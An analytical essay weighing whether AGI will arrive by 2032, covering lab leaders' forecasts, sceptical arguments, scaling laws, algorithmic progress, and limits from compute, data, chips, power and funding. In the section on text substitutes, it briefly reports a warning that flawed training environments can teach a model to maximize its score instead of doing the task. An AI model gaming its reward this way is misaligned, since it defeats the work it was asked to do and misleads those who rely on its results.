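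NDTV also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to be better than humans at almost everything soon after 2027. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. By September, he believed that this process had begun and that progress had sped up since about the summer, according to Zakon.kz's *"Через 6-12 месяцев"* (2026). He called for the industry to slow down, hoping to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

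All three have a commercial interest in these forecasts, since investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and OpenAI may do so in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Altman made his December remarks on stage with the head of Amazon Web Services, as the two companies announced a wider partnership. Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind in August, but he still chairs it and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He also admits he chose "a little bit provocative" language in May to make governments and economists prepare. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it could delay his own products. Some critics have still dismissed such warnings as hype.

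The leaders also see the results of new models before outsiders do, and know what their companies plan to train next. Todd noticed that Altman became much more confident at the time of o3, whose results OpenAI announced in December 2024. Altman wanted to attract investors both before and after that month, so the new results explain the change better than that motive does. But this kind of knowledge mostly covers the next model or two. It makes the leaders' forecasts for 2027 worth considering, but is much less help in predicting whether a problem such as continual learning will be solved by 2030.

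### Barriers that have already fallen

Those who expect AGI soon doubt that LLMs lack something essential, because critics have said so before and larger or better-trained LLMs have often gone on to do what the critics thought they couldn't.

Todd's best example is a prediction LeCun made in 2022. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object sitting on it will move too, but LeCun thought that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about it. Another example is the Winograd schema, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2012 as a test of real understanding. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs common sense to tell that "it" means the trophy. GPT-4 could solve these problems too, though nobody had built a separate common-sense component for it.

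Programming has changed even more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. He thinks AI's abilities improve smoothly while people keep alternating between believing that progress has stalled and believing that a breakthrough will change everything.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that LLMs can never do some particular thing, but it is weaker evidence that they will soon do everything. Scaling was enough to solve the table and trophy examples, but reasoning improved only after developers added a new kind of reinforcement learning. Sceptics could fairly call that a change of approach, although developers could add it to LLMs without starting again. The examples are also selective, because they include only barriers that LLMs have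 overcome and leave out those that remain, such as continual learning.

LeCun himself has become more optimistic about when AGI will arrive, though not about LLMs. In 2024 he said it would take a decade or more, but Todd quotes him as saying in 2025 that it was "several years" away.

### How the case could fail

Todd thinks the most serious danger to his argument is that AI will become superhuman at well-specified tasks but stay poor at messy ones, such as working out what a customer needs or which research idea to pursue. Results on messy tasks are hard to check quickly, and such tasks make up a large part of most office jobs. If coding is half of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, so the engineer's output less than doubles. AI research could have the same problem, with AI writing all the code while people still choose the experiments.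 Companies might then earn too little to pay for ever-larger training runs, and progress would slow after about 2028.

He replies that models have been completing longer and longer tasks, and that people can often break a long task into short ones. This is more convincing for building an app, where each part either works or doesn't, than for choosing a research direction, which may take months to judge.

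The whole case fails on technical grounds only if current methods cannot supply the missing abilities in time and AI research also requires those abilities. If LLMs could do AI research without these abilities, AI might still find a way to develop them.

Events outside the laboratory could also delay AGI. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of the most advanced chips, and a recession or strict new laws could reduce investment. A short deliberate slowdown would matter less. Adding Amodei's extra year or two to Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 gives a date between 2029 and 2031. A long international pause, however, could delay AGI past 2032.

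Even if the case is right about how AGI will arrive, it could be wrong about how long that will take. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it plausible that the events they described for 2027 would take up to five times as long. If those events began in January 2027 and took five times as long, they would end in December 2031. If they began just over a year later, AGI would arrive after 2032.

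## The case for rapid progress but a later or uncertain date

Many people who accept that AI is improving quickly still think nobody should be confident that AGI will arrive by 2032. Unlike Bouchard, they expect LLMs to keep getting better and think AGI could arrive within a few years. But they doubt that rapid progress in coding and mathematics is a good guide to how soon AI will be able to do the rest of intellectual work.

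### What a sceptic can still claim

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction. On these arguments, self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence may be patchier, and social change may be more gradual.

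Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism". Its supporters don't dismiss LLMs as fancy auto-complete, predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious ingredient that machines could never have. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the position but knows of no conclusive argument for it, so he thinks its supporters must accept that the enthusiasts might be right.

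One of his reasons for doubt is that changes this large and fast are rare, so predicting one requires very strong evidence. This counts most against the third claim, because it would require the fastest transformation in history. It counts less against AGI by 2032, because a machine could match people at intellectual work years before it changed much else. Strong evidence can also raise a low starting probability quickly. For example, evidence that is 50 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't would raise a 1% probability to about one in three.

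### Building AGI and feeling its effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want researchers to study how to make such trials faster, and have founded a non-profit, STABL, to work on such questions.

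Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they did not mean that AI was unimportant. Both technologies took decades to change how people live.

Slow institutions delay the effects of AGI, but not necessarily its arrival. If in 2031 an AI can design drugs as well as any expert, it has that ability in 2031 even if its first drug doesn't reach patients until 2039. Someone could therefore agree with Kapoor and colleagues about hospitals, courts and regulators and still expect AGI in 2029.

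The two dates can be far apart even for one forecaster. In 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to automate all remote work by about 2045. But he did not expect annual US economic growth to pass 5% until 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Treating the second date as his forecast for AGI would put it at least ten years too late.

Kapoor and colleagues make another argument that does bear on when AGI arrives. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind. When the researchers asked AI agents to do open-ended research instead, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers don't conclude that AI will never manage this work, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

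### Research inside AI companies

People who expect AGI soon reply that the research that matters happens inside a few companies, where slow institutions make little difference. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on her METR colleagues' findings.

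This is a good answer to anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason to expect AGI after 2032. But AI companies still depend partly on the outside world. Customers help fund larger training runs, and real workplaces provide experience that is hard to simulate. Companies also have to check what their AI produces. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that thousands of agents working together can produce more than people can review.

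### More than intelligence

Erdil (2025) goes further in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, arguing mainly against the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve its own software faster and faster without many more chips. He argues that AI systems doing research in a data centre could not sustain rapid progress by themselves. He put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at around 30%.

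Erdil thinks AI progress also needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world, and that more research effort cannot fully replace either. How much this matters depends on how well one input can substitute for another. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of research effort multiplied by the square root of computing power. A thousandfold increase in effort alone then makes progress about 32 times as fast. If every advance instead needs a fixed amount of both, and computing power is already fully in use, the same increase does not speed up progress at all. Erdil expects something closer to the second case once effort has grown enormously. He adds that many important software improvements seem to work only in very large models, so researchers cannot find them with small experiments.

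On this view, slow adoption would delay AGI. Erdil expects AI progress to speed up substantially only after AI has automated much of the economy, because a faster-growing economy could supply the extra chips and data.

He also doubts that the first AI able to do a job will do it much faster or more cheaply than a person. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as online research. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that the things human brains evolved to do well are the hardest for machines to match. Erdil therefore expects automating all remote work to take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for about ten times the computing power of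 all human brains.

But AGI doesn't require that many chips. A system that could do any intellectual job as well as a person would count as AGI even if the world could run only a million copies of it. So AGI may arrive before all remote work is automated, perhaps by several years.

Erdil's other method has the same limitation. He assumed AI would have automated remote work once Nvidia's yearly revenue reached about $20 trillion, his estimate of the world's wage bill for such work. If revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate, that would take seven or eight years from April 2025, which means 2032 or 2033. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but has since doubled at most twice after inflation. But revenue measures spending on AI, and a system could be able to do a job well before employers pay for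 it.

Erdil described his own arguments against the software-only singularity as "not very strong", and the evidence against the strictest version of them has grown. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without running into a shortage of computing power. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

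Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his forecast has moved earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Kokotajlo together in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He gives the software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In 2025, Erdil gave a tenfold speed-up of this kind about a 10% chance over a decade.

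Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, but if that doesn't happen, he expects a long wait. Spreading the next 30 percentage points evenly from 2029 to 2040 gives a total of about 30% by the end of 2032. This estimate is rough because it treats his two milestones as the same.

### Agents that work like employees

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, reached his date much less formally. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he compared an ideal agent to an employee or an intern. He thought agents at that time were not intelligent enough to fill the role, were bad at using a computer, and could not remember what someone had told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to solve. When Patel asked why he hadn't said one year or fifty,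 Karpathy replied that the problems were "tractable" but difficult, and that a decade felt right after some 15 years of seeing how predictions about AI turned out.

Karpathy learned some of this from his early work at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Developers made real progress only years later, when they built such agents on top of LLMs. Karpathy thinks researchers have repeatedly tried to build complete agents before all the necessary parts existed, and that some may still be missing.

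Programming agents improved much sooner than Andrej Karpathy expected. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. By March he had almost stopped writing code himself, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026) reports.

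In the October interview he had already said that he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, so this was not the complete reversal that news reports described. His estimate of a decade was for an agent that could take an employee's place. In January he complained that agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. A month later he thought they needed human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In October 2026 he wrote that most professionals still saw only a "modest uplift" from AI, while a very small group saw progress "going vertical". He did not give a new date for AGI in any of these remarks.

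### Learning on the job

Patel has changed his mind much more openly. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, in June 2025 he called LLMs' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. New employees often take six months to become useful, and LLMs don't build up experience in the same way.

AI companies hope to get around this by training models on millions of checkable tasks and by letting them consider far more text at once. A model might then keep six months of work in view without changing its parameters. In mid-2026 Patel described a further obstacle in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run it many times in parallel under identical conditions. A thousand agents can each practise on their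 own copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was probably at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

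Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI had solved famous problems even though, as Toby Ord pointed out, there was very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or find new fields of study. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mostly want any method that makes training cheaper or models smarter. A tireless system that combines existing ideas and tests the results could find many such methods. His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind LLMs. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

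Patel has kept most of his earlier diagnosis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He now expects AI researchers to remove these weaknesses by making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

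Cindy Wu, a critic on social media, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that good scores exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The video game is the more useful test because partial success is easy to see. Nearly every attempt at the relativity test would fail, so researchers would learn little from the scores about what to try next. The same problem held back Karpathy's early web agent.

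### Obstacles of unknown length

Karpathy and Bouchard list some of the same missing abilities but reach very different conclusions. Bouchard is almost certain that the work will take more than seven years. Karpathy thought it would take about ten, but admitted that this was an intuition.

A rough calculation shows how much that uncertainty matters. If the median is ten years from October 2025, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between five and twenty years, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 32% chance of finishing by the end of 2032. To get Bouchard's 0.1% with the same median, a forecaster would need to put the same two-thirds chance on a range of nine to eleven years, and nobody has shown that they can predict research that precisely.

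The same uncertainty makes it hard to defend being nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2032, since in this example there is a 68% chance that it arrives later. Forecast dates can also move a long way on modest evidence. Mowshowitz suspects that many people who revised their forecasts in November were catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. He also warns that when progress is exponential, small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically. METR, for example, would not be surprised if the speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Three years of work would take about 28 months with a speed-up of 1.3 times and 12 months with a speed-up of 3 times.

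## Whether compute, data and money can keep driving progress

AI research can speed up only while developers have enough computing power, data and money. All three have grown greatly, but some sceptics argue that each improvement now requires so much more of them than the last that this growth must soon stop producing significant progress.

### The millionfold problem

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power, or compute. The simplest version is

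L = k × C^(−a)

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, C is compute, k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly the error falls. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported an exponent of about 0.05. At that value, doubling compute cuts the error by only about 3%, and ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. At constant prices, a developer who started with a $1 million training run would need a $1 trillion run to halve its error.

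Toby Ord uses this sum to argue against scaling. He agrees with enthusiasts that more compute reliably helps, which they say the smoothness of the curve proves, but he thinks the same curve shows terrible returns.

The arithmetic is correct for that exponent, but it implies a limit on AI only if useful progress requires the error to fall that far and if developers keep using the same methods.

### Small changes in error, large changes in ability

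In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released error figures that AI companies usually keep secret. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had an error of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-4's error was about 0.91, and it could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model with an error of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics.

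If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. The error fell by 23% in total. With an exponent of 0.05, a fall of that size takes about 200 times more compute, far less than a million times more.

That sum is only a rough guide. Some text is impossible to predict, so the error has a floor above zero, and OpenAI does not know how high it is. If the floor is high, the avoidable part of the error has fallen by much more than 23%, and the cost was greater. Pachocki expects important new abilities when the error reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody knows what error would correspond to AGI.

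Ability can also rise while this error hardly changes, because the measurement leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with a comparison of error and ability. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

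| Model | Prediction error | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reinforcement learning that turned GPT-4o into o1 raised the score by 15.5 points without changing the error. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that testers did not use the same settings for every model, but the settings alone probably do not explain gaps this large. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low error guarantees a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum.

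OpenAI's figures also bear on Sutskever's view that the age of scaling ended in 2025. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's error differed little from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

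Ord suspects that the change in slope comes from how OpenAI measured the error. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the sample of code was small. Progress on tests of ability has not sped up by anything close to seven times. The figures are therefore good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but weak evidence of how much more able the models will become.

### How fast methods improve

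Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

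The estimate is very uncertain because k differed between Meta's three families of models. The full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. Using the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores gave a central estimate of ninefold.

These rates change Ord's calculation. At a sixfold gain each year, a millionfold gain takes ln(2^20)/ln(6) years, or about 7.7. If compute also grows fourfold a year, the combined gain is 24-fold a year, and a millionfold gain takes about 4.4 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Using that figure shortens the time by less than a month.

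| Yearly gain from methods | Years to a millionfold gain, methods alone | Years if compute also grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | Never | 10.0 |
| Threefold (an estimate from 2024) | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Ninefold (best methods) | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Fiftyfold (highest estimate) | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Every figure in the table assumes that the exponent stays at 0.05, that the error is far above its floor, and that both growth rates continue. The table also treats a saving measured on tests of ability as a saving in prediction error, though o1 showed that the two can differ.

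Findings by Gundlach and colleagues contradict a further assumption, that methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

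Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so developers got the full benefit only because they kept buying more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that two such scale-dependent changes explain 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this pattern continues, the "methods alone" column is too optimistic, because the gains would shrink once compute stopped growing.

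The largest models tested had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. Training small models can also speed up quickly without any increase in scale. In a public contest to train one in the shortest time, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This 33-fold gain came from 82 separate improvements on the same hardware. Some of it came from code that makes better use of the chips, and the contest is easier than general research because contestants could tune everything to one target.

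Kaplan writes in a post that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Past trends suggested much larger training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. That implies about 10^25 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Growth of 4.1-fold a year from there would have reached about 7 × 10^26 by March 2026, more than seven times the compute used for most of that year's Claude models.

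backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, the disclosure reverses the picture from 2024, when *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that extra compute had contributed more than better methods.

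Compute still matters, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Kaplan still regards it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also calls it an important foundation. A compute shortage could therefore slow progress even if no single training run needed more compute than today's.

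### Text and its substitutes

Larger models need more text. The usual rule is to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, so four times the compute means twice the text. Compute is growing about fourfold a year, so the text needed doubles every year, while the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly. Epoch AI earlier estimated 2028 as the median date by which developers would have used all public human-written text.

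If training runs have been growing more slowly than the trend, as Anthropic's figures suggest, that date moves later. Developers also have substitutes for existing text, such as a model's own correct solutions and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). The prediction error of OpenAI's models fell fastest in 2026, when a shortage of text should already have begun to hurt. But OpenAI measured that error on code, and new code is easier to generate and check automatically than almost any other kind of writing.

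Substitutes for web text cost more, and Kaplan warns that a flawed training environment can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. The substitutes also help less with skills that software cannot score, and they may not produce a system that learns as people do.

So running out of text is unlikely to halt progress in programming or mathematics before 2032, but it could leave other kinds of work further behind.

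### More reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning has both raised AI performance and sped up its improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models scored higher than other models as soon as they appeared and then improved two to three times as fast.

Part of that faster trend may be temporary. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the overall budget. Companies rarely publish the split, so outsiders can't tell how close each company is to this point. Anthropic's figures, though, suggest that it could put several times more compute into reinforcement learning and still have a run no larger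 than the old trend predicted.

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the effect on seven sets of tasks, as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate* reports. Success on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the institute let agents use ten million tokens instead of one million. Some cybersecurity tasks needed 50 million. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. But on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard token budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

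Agents' token use grows faster than task length. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour and billions on one that takes a 40-hour week, so a task that takes a human 40 times as long uses about 1,000 times as many tokens.

Suppose tokens cost $5 per million. A one-hour task that uses a million tokens then costs $5. A one-week task that uses a billion tokens costs $5,000, or $125 for each hour of human work it replaces, which is competitive with what many experts charge. If token use kept growing at this rate, a 40-week project would use a trillion tokens and cost $5 million, or more than $3,000 an hour. The system could do the project but would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost.

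Falling prices and better models should reduce these costs, and an agent may be able to split a long project into cheaper parts. Thinking time is therefore mainly a cost problem, which could delay AGI by a few years if the definition includes a price limit, and by much less if it doesn't.

### Chips and electricity

Chips are a harder limit, because factories and data centres take years to build. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. He told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably many more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and test new ideas. These competing needs help explain why GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

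You considers it unrealistic to release a model 100 times larger every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. A release every three years might be feasible, but it would still require capacity to grow nearly fivefold a year, which You calls ambitious.

Prices suggest that demand for AI chips has been growing faster than supply. The cost of renting them used to fall by about 30% a year. In early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Higher prices make each experiment more expensive, but they also give investors a reason to build more data centres.

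Electricity could also become a limit, as a rough calculation shows. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a training run on 200,000 chips needs 280 megawatts. That fits easily within the largest AI sites due for completion in 2026, which draw about one gigawatt. But if compute for the largest runs keeps growing 4.1-fold a year while chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, a single run would need about 180 gigawatts after six years, more than a third of the average electricity use of the United States.

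No company could connect that much power by 2032. For the next two or three years, though, developers can split a training run across several sites or build their own generators, so limits on electricity supply mostly add cost and delay.

### Money

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in compute. The compute a dollar buys increases about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, spending has to grow about 3.2-fold a year, or nearly a thousandfold over six years.

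Today's training runs are affordable. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would cost around $2 billion. But if spending rose at the same rate for six years, an equivalent run at the end of 2032 would cost about $2 trillion. Only an industry that already earned a sizeable share of the world's income could pay for that.

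Investment is very large but growing more slowly than this. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The Next Web reports that the building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

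Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could reach about $740 billion in 2026, 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to figures in Fortune and Tom's Hardware. Chips also provide 1.3 times as much compute per dollar, so the compute these companies can buy each year has grown about 2.3-fold, well short of fourfold. If compute grows 2.3-fold a year and better methods add a sixfold gain each year, the millionfold increase takes 5.3 years instead of 4.4.

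By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But The Wall Street Journal reported that by the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

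Anthropic has done better. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks its annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, 15 times the current rate, according to The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky*. That implies about $80 billion now. Aschenbrenner's fund has a large stake in Anthropic, so his prediction deserves less weight than the current revenue figure.

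Investors disagree about whether spending on AI will pay off. Chip stocks held by Aschenbrenner's fund collapsed in July, and bondholders increasingly doubt the long-term contracts of firms that rent out compute. Yet in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A loss of confidence could stop the construction of new data centres within months. Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers could still use them to look for better methods.

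### What a compute slowdown would do to forecasts

A one-off loss of compute sets a company back less than people might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step in ability needs several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back only part of a step. If compute and methods together improve 24-fold a year, losing half the compute sets the company back less than three months, provided research on methods continues as before.

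That condition may not hold, because research needs compute too. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) considers a company that devotes 64% of its compute to making AI more capable. It estimates that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. On that estimate, losing more than three-quarters of its research compute would set the company back by much less than the time left until 2032. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has seen no such shortage at Anthropic so far, though the company redacted the detailed analysis.

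A lasting fall in the growth rate of compute would do more damage than a temporary one because the losses build up every year. Compute is very unlikely to keep growing fourfold a year until the end of 2032. Finance and chip production are the limits most likely to end that growth, perhaps by 2028 or 2029. If they did not, electricity would become a serious limit soon afterwards. The supply of text and the cost of letting models think for longer are more likely to make progress expensive and uneven than to stop it.

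Suppose compute grows 2.3-fold a year in 2027 and 2028, then only 1.3-fold a year once budgets stop growing and only better chips add compute. If better methods still multiply effective compute sixfold a year, it will be about 700,000 times today's level by the end of 2032. If the slowdown in compute cuts the gain from methods to 2.5-fold a year after 2028, effective compute will be about 21,000 times today's level. For comparison, it grew about 300,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

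Even a serious slowdown in compute could therefore still allow another very large increase before 2032. The size of that increase depends much more on whether researchers keep finding better methods. If they found none from 2027 onwards, the same chips and budgets would produce an increase of only about 15 times.

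## Whether current methods can learn and invent as people do

Even another 20,000-fold increase in effective compute would not produce AGI if LLMs lacked some ability that compute can't supply. Sceptics have proposed several such abilities, and the evidence on most of them changed a great deal in 2026.

### Learning from little experience

Bouchard's main evidence that AI has poor sample efficiency is that AlphaStar had 60,000 years of practice at StarCraft II, while a human professional has had at most 23.

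The size of this gap depends on how one counts practice. A professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would have about 3.3 years of continuous practice, which raises the ratio from about 2,600 to 18,000. But *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar as a league of 12 agents that trained for 44 days, nine of them mainly to expose the others' weaknesses. If the 60,000 years cover the whole league, each agent averaged 5,000. DeepMind's earlier version, which beat two professionals under looser restrictions, needed far less practice. According to bit-tech, each of its agents played for up to 200 years, or 60 times as long as the ten-year professional.

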